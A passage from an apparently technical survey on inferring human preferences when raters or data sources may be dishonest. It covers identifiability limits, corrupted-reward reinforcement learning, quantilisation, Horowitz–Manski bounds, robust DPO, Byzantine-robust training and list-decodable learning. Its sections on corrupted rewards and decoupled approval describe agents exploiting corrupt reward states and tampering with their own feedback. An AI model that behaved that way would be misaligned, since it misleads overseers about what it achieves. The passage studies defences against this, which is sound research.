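The argument may also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, which few people accept. A physicist explains events by applying laws to initial conditions, but could also write the whole history of the universe into the laws and leave the initial conditions empty. However, physicists can test how they split the two by varying the starting conditions of an experiment, and the split doesn't matter if they only want to predict events. It does matter for an AI that serves someone, because the AI has to know which part of the explanation is the person's values.

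The claim about length is also weaker than the rest of the argument. If people's behaviour really comes from values and biases, the shortest description of that behaviour might be one that includes those values and biases, however long it is. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim as a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments.

A preference for short programs might slightly favour the sincere explanation of a rater's choices over its mirror image, in which the rater has the opposite values and picks bad replies on purpose. If the minus signs needed to reverse the values and the choices add five bits, the mirror image is 32 times less probable before any feedback arrives. But more feedback can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict the same choices, and which one needs the minus signs can depend on the programming language. Kosoy's rule in PreDCA avoids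 the reversed goal by favouring goals that the person achieved better than chance. This assumes that people try to get what they want, and a rater who picks bad replies on purpose violates that assumption.

People routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what people tend to value and what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone cannot supply. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong denies that the result supports radical scepticism. In the optimistic scenario, an algorithm learns enough from a few labelled examples of preferences and biases to make sense of psychology papers and novels, and then learns the rest from them. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the algorithm treats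 a psychology paper as just more human behaviour to predict. Nobody has shown which scenario is closer to the truth.

The discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about inferring a complete utility function from behaviour, shows how hard it is to choose a good normative assumption. An AI needs an account of people's mistakes if it is meant to do better than they do rather than only imitate them. One suggested assumption is that people may be mistaken in anything they do, except in what they say about how they want their lives to go. The participant whose proposal prompted this suggestion replied that they were almost certainly mistaken about that too.

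### Safe states and cross-checks

Everitt and colleagues limit the corruption in two ways. In some states, called safe, the agent always sees the true reward, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, where the agent can reach any state and stay there, and where good states are common. For example, at least half the risky states are worth 0.5 or more.

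Even then, an agent that learns only from the reward of its current state can do almost as badly as possible. Suppose ten risky states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two are corrupt. The agent tries them all and settles in the state that shows 1.0. But the true rewards of that state and the one that shows 0.1 could be swapped. The agent would then lose 0.9 at every step, however long it runs. In general, the regret per step can reach 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states.

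An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward, instead of maximising it, has the same problem. It still comes to prefer some state because of what it observed, and in one of the possible worlds that state is among the worst. The theorem holds except in a few special cases, such as when the agent's initial beliefs leave it indifferent between states.

It helps to get feedback about a state from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The true values could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so the agent can rule out only (1, 0). Now suppose each state provides feedback about both, and the feedback from each is (0, 1). Any other values would require both states to be corrupt, so the true values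 must be (0, 1).

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, five reports are enough because at most two can be wrong, so at least three are correct and agree. The average regret per step then falls to zero for the agent that treats rewards as evidence. The equivalent for raters is a reply judged by more than 2q people, at most q of them dishonestly. This works only if the honest raters agree, which they often don't when judging tone or helpfulness.

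Inferring rewards from a supervisor's actions only partly meets the condition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent always sees the supervisor choose the action that favours the agent's current state. Either the supervisor likes that state, or the agent misperceives the supervisor whenever it is there. The agent cannot tell which is true because it gets no information about the supervisor's preference from any other state. Stories about many situations or careful evaluations in a laboratory known to be safe could provide enough cross-checks.

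Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, described another form of corruption that an agent can learn despite. Suppose pressing a button adds ten points to every rating. An ordinary agent gets the extra points when it is rated for pressing the button, so it learns to press it. Uesato and colleagues instead draw two actions independently, one to carry out and one to ask the supervisor about. The extra points then go to whichever action the supervisor was asked about, so on average they favour no action. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, standard agents tampered with their feedback, but agents trained this way did not. The proof requires the bonus to be the same for every action, so it does not cover a rater who adds ten points only to replies that mention a sponsor.

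### Choosing at random among good options

When cross-checks are unavailable, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less strictly. A quantilising agent sets a threshold δ and picks at random from all the states whose observed reward is at least δ. If good states are common, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass the threshold. At most q of these are corrupt, so the agent probably lands in a state that is really worth δ or more. With the best choice of δ, which is 1 − √(q/n) for n states, Everitt and colleagues prove that

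regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 32 states pass it. The regret is then at most about 0.06, whereas an agent that picks the highest observed reward could lose almost everything. If two of ten states are corrupt, the bound on regret rises to 0.69.

The researchers tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, each goal tile was worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilising agents with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, over 100 runs of a million steps each.

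| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, quantilising with δ = 0.2 | True reward, quantilising with δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile. Quantilising did much better on average, but its results varied widely between runs. The formula gives δ = 0.8 for this grid, though that threshold did badly with one goal tile. Most tiles on the grid are nearly worthless, so the assumption behind the bound does not hold.

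Not all randomness gives this protection. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that occasionally acts at random almost always ends up in the corrupt state, because most actions lead there. A quantilising agent with a low enough threshold chooses at random between the two states, so it picks the good one half the time. Quantilising is therefore better suited to a dishonest group that inflates the scores of a few replies than to one that inflates the scores of thousands.

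### Modelling the rater

More recent work tries to remove the ambiguity by modelling how raters arrive at their answers. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, consider an evaluator who cannot fully follow what an AI has done. The evaluator values certain features of the AI's work and scores each piece by the features they believe it has. The developer knows these beliefs but not how much the evaluator values each feature.

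In one example, an evaluator scores computer code and never notices a security vulnerability. The scores then contain no information about how the evaluator values vulnerabilities, so a reward function that rewards them fits as well as one that penalises them. Adding a program with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. If a plain, valid program scores 1 and a similar one with an obvious vulnerability scores −4, the vulnerability must be worth −5. The developer can also correct the evaluator's mistakes. If the first program contained a vulnerability that the evaluator missed, its true value is −4.

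Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every feature combination that can occur is a weighted sum, with negative weights allowed, of the combinations the evaluator believed they saw. They accept that nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs exactly, and suggest using large AI models to approximate them. The method corrects for mistaken beliefs but assumes the scores are sincere. An evaluator who wanted vulnerabilities and reversed every score would produce the same scores, 1 and −4, and the developer would again infer −5 when the true value was +5.

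Removing the sign ambiguity requires an assumption about honesty. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let a rater's reliability depend on characteristics such as age, and allow it to be negative. To estimate reliability and reward separately, they require part of the reliability formula to be known and non-zero. For instance, a developer might set reliability at 1 + γ × (hours since the last break) and estimate γ from the data. This formula assumes that raters who have just had a break are honest, because it gives them a reliability of exactly 1, and that assumption fixes the sign for everyone else.

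Hosseini and colleagues' method depends on most raters being reliable. It starts with equal positive trust in every rater and equal scores for all items, so the first training step follows the majority. As the scores develop, raters who consistently disagree with them acquire negative trust, and the method learns from their reversed answers. In simulations with three reliable raters and one adversary, it found the correct sign for the scores in all 200 runs, compared with 36% when training started from large random scores. With one reliable rater and three adversaries, it chose the wrong sign every time.

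## What a known limit on dishonest sources reveals

A developer who knows that at most a certain fraction of the answers are dishonest can work out a range for what the honest raters want, without modelling how anyone answers. The economists Horowitz and Manski derived such ranges for data with errors of any kind in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (1992), later published in a journal as *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (1995). Their main assumption is that the share of the data that is wrong is at most λ, where λ is below 1.

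### Two sets of bounds

In the running example, α is now the honest share of the answers, h is the fraction of honest answers that favour A, and d is the fraction of dishonest answers that do. If Q is the observed share for A, then

Q = αh + (1 − α)d, so h = (Q − (1 − α)d) / α.

The value of h is lowest if every dishonest answer is A (d = 1) and highest if every dishonest answer is B (d = 0). These extremes are furthest apart when the dishonest share is as large as the limit allows, so

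(Q − λ)/(1 − λ) ≤ h ≤ Q/(1 − λ),

cut to the range from 0 to 1. With Q = 0.6 and λ = 0.2, h lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Out of 100 answers, 60 are A and up to 20 are dishonest. If those 20 are all A, then 40 of the 80 honest answers favour A. If they are all B, 60 of the 80 do.

These bounds describe only the people who answered honestly. A contractor who let a chatbot choose also has an opinion, and the developer may want to count it. Let g be the share that would have favoured A if everyone had answered honestly, and u the fraction of the dishonest answers that would have been A. Then

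g = αh + (1 − α)u = Q + (1 − α)(u − d).

Suppose whether a source is dishonest doesn't depend on what its honest answer would have been. Then u equals h, so g also equals h and has the same bounds. Horowitz and Manski call this contaminated sampling. The assumption is plausible if contractors turn to chatbots when they are tired, whatever the replies look like.

It is not plausible if a company pays people who prefer B to choose A. In corrupted sampling, dishonesty may depend on the honest answer in any way, so u − d can be anything from −1 to 1. The bounds are then

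Q − λ ≤ g ≤ Q + λ,

again cut to the range from 0 to 1. In the example, g lies between 0.4 and 0.8. It is 0.4 if 20 people who prefer B all answered A.

Horowitz and Manski prove that both sets of bounds are tight, meaning every value inside them is compatible with the data and the limit. The bounds therefore give the identified sets for h and g.

### How large a majority has to be

An honest majority for A is certain only if the lower bound is above one half. Under contaminated sampling this requires λ < 2Q − 1, and under corrupted sampling it requires λ < Q − 0.5.

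| Observed share for A | Largest safe limit, contaminated sampling | Largest safe limit, corrupted sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 10% |
| 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 40% |

A tie is possible at exactly the limit in the table. With a 60% majority and a limit of 20%, the developer can rule out an honest majority for B under contaminated sampling, but not under corrupted sampling.

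More answers make Q more precise but do not bring the bounds closer together. Horowitz and Manski illustrate this with a survey of 60,000 US households about their incomes in 1989. At most 12.1% of the households could not be interviewed or gave incomplete answers, and the Census Bureau filled in their missing data with its own estimates. In the published figures, 51.5% of households had incomes below $30,000. Among the households that answered fully, the share must be between 44.8% and 58.6%. Among all households, including those with missing data, it must be between 39.4% and 63.6%. A simple random sample of 60,000 households would have a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points.

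The observed share always lies inside the bounds, so no number of answers can disprove the claim that everyone was honest. The developer therefore needs some other reason to choose a value for λ. The Census Bureau knew how many households had not answered, but a developer has no such record of dishonesty. A well-known textbook on robust statistics, which Horowitz and Manski quote, describes errors in 1–10% of routine data as normal. By contrast, the pronoun study described earlier disregarded more than half of its crowdworkers.

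The limit also has to apply to the comparison in question. If 1,000 comparisons each get the same number of answers and 5% of all answers are dishonest, every answer to 50 of the comparisons could be dishonest.

### Judging errors before and after seeing the data

Statisticians had studied bad data for decades before Horowitz and Manski. In the standard model, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each observation comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. Researchers in robust statistics look for estimators that the observations from the arbitrary distribution cannot move very far.

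One measure of success is an estimator's breakdown point, the largest fraction of bad data it can tolerate before that data can push the estimate to the edge of its possible range. An average of unbounded numbers has a breakdown point of zero, because one extreme value can move it arbitrarily far. The median has a breakdown point of one half. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) also uses a graded version, the smallest fraction of bad data that can move an estimate by a given amount.

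Before anyone collects the data, these measures describe what could go wrong by fixing the honest distribution and deriving what a developer might observe. Horowitz and Manski instead start from the observed data and work out which honest distributions could have produced them. The two approaches can give different answers even in simple cases. If 60% of honest raters favour A, a dishonest share of one sixth can make the observed result a tie. But if 60% of the observed ratings favour A, the dishonest share must reach one fifth before the honest raters could be tied.

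The difference is larger for averages. Before seeing any data, a developer cannot bound how far a few dishonest answers might move an average of unbounded numbers. After seeing the data, the developer can easily calculate the bounds under contaminated sampling. Removing the highest fraction λ of the answers and averaging the rest gives the lower bound, and removing the lowest fraction λ instead gives the upper bound.

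Suppose the scores for a reply are roughly bell-shaped, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and at most 10% are dishonest. The honest average then lies between about 68 and 72. Under corrupted sampling, the people behind the dishonest scores might have wanted to give 0 or 100, so the average could be anywhere from 61 to 75. In that case the median has a narrower range, between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the observed scores, or about 67.5 to 72.5.

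### Whether to report a single estimate

Horowitz and Manski object to the usual aim of robust statistics, which is to produce one good estimate. Under the assumptions of robust statistics, the data identify only bounds on the quantity of interest. Horowitz and Manski therefore see no clear reason to estimate the quantity with a single number, and think it more natural to estimate the bounds.

Horowitz and Manski reject one defence of single estimates, which is that researchers can use them without choosing a value for λ. They argue that without a limit, nobody can say how far the estimate might be from the truth, or even whether the error is finite, and that once a limit is set, the estimate adds nothing to the bounds. They also argue that robust statistics already relies on a limit, since a breakdown point of one half is useful only to someone who believes that less than half the data is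 bad. They accept, however, that the usual robust estimates fall inside the bounds.

The case for robust estimators is stronger when researchers know something about the shape of the honest data. If honest measurements follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, the median of n observations has a squared error of order σ²(1/n + ε²), as *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) explains. Computing the median doesn't require knowing ε, and the result is accurate if ε is small. Additional structure can help even more. In the regressions described in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025), arbitrary contamination affects only the noise, so researchers with enough data can recover the true relationship even if nearly all the noise is contaminated.

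Knowing how much to trust the estimate is harder. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (2025) notes that the usual error formula cannot be turned into a valid confidence interval when ε is unknown. Other intervals for bell-shaped data shrink extremely slowly as data accumulate. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study a milder case in which the bad observations have shifted averages but the same bell-shaped noise as the good ones. If both the bad share and the amount of noise are unknown, no valid interval can shrink faster than n^(−1/8), so halving its length takes at least 256 times as much data, compared with four times as much for an ordinary confidence interval.

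This supports Horowitz and Manski's point about λ, even where their objection to single estimates is weakest. A single comparison between A and B also gives a distribution of answers with no shape to exploit. Any mixture of honest and dishonest answers yields a percentage choosing A, just as honest answers alone would, and the median answer is the majority's choice.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

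*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) applies robust statistics to preference training. Its method, Hölder-DPO, replaces the loss function in direct preference optimisation (DPO). It also estimates how many labels are wrong, and which ones, without verified examples.

In ordinary DPO, the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability have the most influence. If the model gives the recorded choice a 5% chance, that label gets a weight of 0.95. Hölder-DPO multiplies this weight by the label's probability raised to a power γ, normally 2. The weight becomes 0.95 × 0.05², or about 0.002, so a label with a very low probability under the model has almost no effect. Statisticians call this property redescending. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that ordinary DPO and four of its variants lack it.

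To estimate the share of flipped labels, the method lets all the model's probabilities shrink by a common factor ξ. Flipped labels barely influence the fit, so ξ should match the share of the data that is clean, and 1 − ξ estimates the rest. The method then marks that share of the labels as wrong, starting with the least probable. It depends on three assumptions:

- Fewer than half the labels are flipped.
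- The model can reproduce the clean preferences exactly.
- When it does, the flipped labels have probabilities close to zero.

The last assumption largely settles the question that the bounds leave open. In the 60% example, if honest raters almost always choose A over B, about 40% of the labels must be flipped. If all the raters are honest and 40% of them prefer B, none are flipped. Both accounts fit the data, but the assumption rules out the second, in which honest raters often disagree.

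The main test with known errors was close to meeting these conditions. Fujisawa and colleagues generated continuations of film reviews, ranked them with a sentiment model and dropped the pairs with similar scores. They then flipped between 10% and 40% of the 10,000 training labels at random. Hölder-DPO produced better-scoring text than all the methods it was compared with, and its estimates of the flipped share were accurate up to 20%. Above that, they were too low. With 40% flipped, the estimate also depended on γ:

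| γ | Estimated share flipped | Share of marked labels that were really flipped | Average reward of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 0.94 |
| 4 | 31% | 89% | 0.94 |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 0.95 |

The training worked well for most values of γ, but a developer who did not know the true share could not tell which estimate to believe. The estimates were nearly perfect in a second test, which used dialogues and again had randomly flipped labels.

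When the researchers applied the method to Anthropic's original preference data without flipping any labels, it estimated that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Removing the marked labels improved the results of every training method they tried, as judged by GPT-4. This suggests that the method is useful for cleaning data, although GPT-4's judgments show only that the remaining labels match its preferences. The results don't suggest that a quarter of the labels were dishonest, because many of the marked examples were harmful requests where both replies gave the information, and honest raters may well disagree about which is better.

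A developer could still use the 25% as a rough value for λ. An honest majority would then require more than 62.5% of the answers under contaminated sampling and more than 75% under corrupted sampling.

### When sources answer many questions

If the data record who gave each answer, a developer can look for dishonest sources as well as dishonest answers. This helps a great deal when all the honest sources are alike. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) study sources that each supply m examples, with the honest ones all drawing from the same distribution. Their method trusts a source if its data resemble the data from at least half of the other sources. If fewer than half the sources are dishonest, the excess error falls to zero as m grows.

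Merging all the data first removes this advantage. In the worst case, with 20% of the sources dishonest, any method that ignores which source supplied which data has more than a 5% chance of an error rate above 3%, however much data it gets. Even when the sources are kept separate, adding more of them is not enough, and m, the number of examples from each source, has to grow. For example, suppose a type of request is so rare that only one in five honest sources has an example of it. If 20% of the sources are dishonest, they can supply more false answers about it than the honest sources supply true ones.

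Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, allow honest sources to differ slightly. Each gives k answers and chooses A with a probability within η of the target. If a fraction λ of the sources are dishonest, Qiao and Valiant can construct two situations with identical data whose targets differ by

2η + λ/√(2k),

even with infinitely many sources. With λ = 0.2, k = 50 and η = 0, the target could be 49% or 51%. With η = 0.05, it could be 44% or 56%. More answers per source reduce the part of the gap caused by dishonesty. They don't reduce the part that comes from η, because all the honest sources might lean in the same direction. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (2019) provides a fast algorithm for this kind of problem that works whenever less than half the sources are dishonest.

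Raters with different tastes are a harder case. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always choose the longer reply and 40 always choose the shorter one, and at most 20 are dishonest. Neither group is small enough to be entirely dishonest, so the honest raters cannot all agree. But any 20 raters could be dishonest, so the share of honest raters who prefer longer replies is again between 50% and 75%. Asking the raters more questions about length would not narrow this range.

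### How disagreement hides dishonest sources

Computer scientists have studied this problem for models trained on data spread across many machines. Each machine sends a central server a gradient, which is the change to the model that would most improve the model's results on that machine's data. Some machines may be Byzantine, meaning they can send anything, and they are not identified to the server.

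*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes an attack in which all the dishonest machines copy the same honest machine. No filter can distinguish the copies from the original, but together the copies give that machine's data too much influence. The researchers tested the attack on handwritten digit recognition, with 5 dishonest machines out of 25.

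| Method of combining gradients | Accuracy, similar data on all machines | Accuracy, different data on each machine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93% | 93% |
| Median of each component | 91% | 64% |
| Krum, which picks the gradient closest to the others | 90% | 37% |

The two robust methods did worse than the plain average because they discard unusual gradients, including honest ones. If 51 honest sources report +1 and 50 report −1, the median is +1 although the average is close to zero. Karimireddy and colleagues improve such methods by first averaging the gradients in small random groups, which makes the methods' inputs less varied, but one dishonest machine then corrupts its whole group's average.

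Some error remains however long training lasts. It is proportional to the share of machines that are dishonest multiplied by the variance of the honest gradients, so it disappears if the honest machines agree. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) proves a similar limit by constructing two problems that have different solutions but give the training algorithm the same information.

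Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that disagreement also lowers the breakdown point. Their proof divides the sources into three groups. Here is a version with 100 raters and a system that has to choose how long its replies should be:

- 20 raters strongly want long replies.
- 60 raters want short replies but care only a tenth as much.
- 20 raters strongly want short replies.

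The developer knows that 80 of the 100 raters are honest. If the dishonest raters are the 20 who strongly want short replies, the best compromise for the others is 77% of the way from short to long. If the dishonest raters are the 20 who want long replies, the best length is short. The developer receives the same feedback in both cases and has to choose one length, so it will be wrong in at least one of them. The less the other 60 raters care about length, the further apart the two best lengths are.

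In the general result, G² measures how much the honest sources disagree even at their best compromise, and B² measures how quickly their disagreement can grow as the model moves away from it. With f dishonest sources out of n, no method can guarantee a limited error unless f/n is below 1/(2 + B²). Below that point, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to

G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f).

The breakdown point is the usual one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1, and one sixth for B = 2. With 20 dishonest sources out of 100, the fraction in the formula is 1/3 for B² = 0 and 1 for B² = 2, and the error is unbounded once B² reaches 3.

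These are worst cases, and actual attacks may do less damage. In one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments, a robust method successfully trained a simple regression with three dishonest machines out of ten, although each honest machine held only one distinct data point. The researchers tried four known attacks, which is weaker evidence than a guarantee against every attack. When the sources are raters, knowing only that most of them are honest may not be enough for a developer, because the share of dishonest raters that training can tolerate depends on how much the honest ones disagree.

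### Different rates for different answers

Developers often trust some sources more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, let each data point i have its own probability λᵢ of being corrupt. For data that lie within a distance r of some centre, they prove that the best achievable squared error in estimating the average is, up to a constant factor,

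r² × the smallest value, over all thresholds t, of (1/N(t) + t²),

where N(t) is the number of points with λᵢ ≤ t. The first term falls as the developer includes more data, and the second rises as the data become less reliable. Simply averaging the points below the best threshold achieves this error, so the developer can discard the rest without losing much.

Suppose a developer has 100 scores from vetted raters, with a corruption rate of 1%, and 10,000 from crowdworkers, with a rate of 20%. The expression in brackets is about 0.010 for the vetted scores alone and 0.040 for all the scores together, so the developer should drop the crowdworkers. With only ten vetted scores, it is about 0.10 for the vetted scores alone, so including the crowdworkers is better. The two choices are about equal with 25 vetted scores, though this threshold is approximate because the formula leaves out constant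 factors. Adding more crowdworkers would never bring the figure for the combined data below 0.04.

The developer has to know the rates, or at least upper limits that are correct to within a constant factor. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that past performance can often supply them. This is reasonable for faulty sensors, but a rater's record may be misleading if their honesty depends on the topic. In the earlier example, raters are dishonest only about one company's products, and every answer they give about those products is false. A developer who gave each of their answers a corruption rate of 2% would trust them as much about those products as about anything else.

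## Honest minorities, lists of answers and verified data

Most of the methods described so far need an honest majority, which a developer may not have. Unreliable sources can outnumber reliable ones even when nobody lies. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) mentions a survey in which more than 60% of respondents wrongly said, with high confidence, that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

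### Two clusters, one of them honest

Suppose 200 raters each score the same 100 replies. Half the raters' scores scatter around one set of averages, and the other half's scatter in exactly the same way around averages 20 points higher. If half the raters are honest, either group could be the honest one, and the data would be the same in both cases.

A method that returns a single answer must therefore return the same one in both cases. If it returns the lower averages, it is 20 points out whenever the higher group is honest, and if it returns the midpoint, it is always 10 points out. The dishonest raters choose the size of the gap, so only the length of the scale limits the error. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) uses this argument to explain why one answer is not enough when α = 1/2. The problem gets worse with a smaller honest share, because at α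 = 0.25 the dishonest raters can supply three shifted copies of the honest data.

### Returning a short list

Charikar and colleagues suggest that such copies may be the only serious obstacle. If so, a method could return the average of each cluster, guaranteeing that one of them is about right. This is list-decodable learning, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008. A problem is solvable in this sense if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within distance ε of the truth.

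The list can be short because dishonest data can affect it in only two ways. Data that resemble the honest data can move the honest cluster's average only a little, while data that differ a lot form a separate cluster, which adds an entry to the list without changing the honest one. Each cluster must also be large enough to contain all the honest data, so there can be only about 1/α clusters.

For averages, the guarantee applies to n data points, each a list of d numbers, such as one rater's scores for d replies. It has three conditions:

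- A fraction α of the points are independent draws from the honest distribution.
- The honest distribution has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, including directions that combine several replies.
- There are at least d/α points in total.

The other points can be anything, even if somebody chose them after seeing the honest ones. The algorithm then very probably returns a number of candidates proportional to 1/α, and the best of them is within a constant multiple of

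σ√(log(2/α)/α)

of the honest average. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough. Leaving out the constant, the error is about 2.9σ for α = 0.25, 5.5σ for α = 0.1 and 23σ for α = 0.01.

These errors are distances across all d scores together, so they are smaller than they look when d is large. If honest scores vary independently with a standard deviation of σ, a typical honest rater's scores lie about σ√d from the average, which is 10σ for 100 replies and 100σ for 10,000. The bound on the list's error stays the same as the number of replies grows, but it guarantees very little for a single reply.

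To find the candidates, the algorithm gives every data point its own estimate of the average. It fits these estimates to the points as closely as it can while keeping them all inside a small ellipse, so a dishonest point can affect an honest point's estimate only by changing the ellipse's shape. If the fit is poor, the algorithm removes the points responsible. It then groups the estimates into clusters, repeats the process within each cluster and returns one candidate for each.

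The condition on σ matters when honest raters disagree. If they split evenly into two camps, the standard deviation along the line between the camps' averages is at least half the distance between those averages. The list could meet the guarantee by containing each camp's average, even though the average of all the honest raters lies halfway between them. The list also does not show which clusters contain liars and which contain sincere people with unusual tastes.

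Charikar and colleagues also extend their method to other kinds of learning, but the guarantee can become almost meaningless. In their example, a model learns yes-or-no labels using the logistic loss, the measure of error that Bradley–Terry reward models also use. Giving every item the same score already achieves a loss of 0.69, and the guarantee doesn't ensure a lower one. A developer therefore has no guarantee of getting a useful list of reward models.

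### More accurate lists

If the honest data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, algorithms can reduce the error to about √(log(1/α)). No method can do much better while keeping the length of the list polynomial in 1/α. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, ask what a longer list can achieve. They prove that an error of ε is possible with a list of length

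L = exp(C log²(1/α)/ε²),

where C is a constant, and that every method needs a list of roughly this form. The length does not depend on d.

Their argument starts with unlimited data, where a candidate for the honest average is plausible if a bell curve centred on it, shrunk to a fraction α of its height, fits under the observed distribution everywhere. The plausible averages form the identified set, since each could be the honest average if the dishonest data accounted for the rest of the distribution.

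If k plausible averages are all far apart, we can divide the space into k regions, each containing the points nearest to one average. At least half of each bell curve lies in its own region, so each region holds at least a fraction α/2 of the observed data. The regions don't overlap, so k can be at most 2/α, which is eight when α = 0.25. Chen and colleagues use the geometry of bell curves to extend this reasoning to averages that are closer together. The identified set may contain infinitely many averages, but a finite list can come within ε of every one.

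The list grows very quickly as the error shrinks. With α = 0.25 and C set to 1 for illustration, an error of 0.5 requires about 2,200 candidates and an error of 0.1 requires about 10⁸³. The efficient algorithm also needs a number of data points that grows exponentially with L. For now, the result mainly shows how much the data determine in principle.

### Choosing from the list with verified data

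In what Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning, the developer also has a few data points known to come from the honest distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes a number of verified points proportional to log m. For example, if each verified point rules out half the remaining wrong candidates, ten points are enough to choose from about a thousand. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives an example in which the untrusted data leave only two possibilities, that every item is good or that every item is bad. Verifying one item then shows whether all the others are good or bad. Similarly, a little verified data can determine the sign when Maya's answers fit both her real scores and their opposites.

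Even a list of 10⁸³ candidates is manageable by this standard. Chen and colleagues need about (log L)/ε² verified points, where the division by ε² reflects the difficulty of telling close candidates apart. The alternative is to ignore the untrusted data and average the verified points, which takes about d/ε² of them. Again setting constants to 1, with α = 0.25 and d = 1,000:

| Target error | Verified points needed with the list | Verified points needed alone |
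|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 19,000 | 100,000 |

The untrusted data help here because the honest data have a known shape in many dimensions. A developer who knows only that scores lie within a fixed range does better to discard very unreliable scores once there are enough verified ones, as the formula from Chaudhuri and colleagues showed.

A method that succeeds with k verified points can also produce a list of candidate answers when the developer has none. The developer picks k points at random from the untrusted data, treats them as verified, records the result and repeats. A random set of k points is entirely honest with probability about αᵏ, so about (1/α)ᵏ attempts should include one such set. With α = 0.25 and k = 3, that is 64 attempts, which have about a 63% chance of including an honest set. About 190 attempts would raise the chance to 95%. Three verified points would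 make the guessing unnecessary, but without them the developer can't tell which attempt succeeded.

### Workers who judge only a few items

In practice, no rater judges every item. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) studies workers who each rate a small random selection, while the developer judges a few items. Without the developer's judgements, a dishonest majority could copy the reliable workers' habits exactly while favouring different items. According to Meister and Valiant, this method requires each worker to rate a number of items proportional to 1/(ε⁴α³), where ε is the permitted error. For α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1, that is 640,000 items before constant factors.

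Meister and Valiant's method needs far fewer ratings from each worker. Suppose 30% of workers are honest and make no mistakes, and each worker answers yes or no about two replies. Workers who judged the same two replies can give four pairs of answers, such as yes for the first and no for the second. At least 30% of these workers give the correct pair. The other three pairs share at most 70%, so at least one of them has less than 25%. The developer can discard every pair with 25% or less without losing the correct one.

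Repeating this for every pair of replies rules out most combinations of answers. The remaining combinations fall into groups of similar answers, and the number of groups doesn't grow with the number of replies. A fixed number of verified replies can then identify the right group.

If each worker judges r items and honest workers are wrong with probability p, the method works when

α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ.

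If each worker answers ten items and honest workers make no mistakes, one honest worker in 1,024 is enough. If honest workers are wrong 10% of the time, the requirement rises to one in 357. With fewer honest workers than required, the dishonest workers can make every pattern of answers equally common, so the data contain no information.

To work with honest shares this small, the method needs a number of workers that grows like nʳ, where n is the number of items and r is the number each worker judges. For 1,000 replies, that is about a million workers if each judges two replies, and 10³⁰ if each judges ten. The method also allows a small fraction of its final answers to be wrong, and the guarantee doesn't rule out dishonest workers concentrating those errors on the replies they care about.

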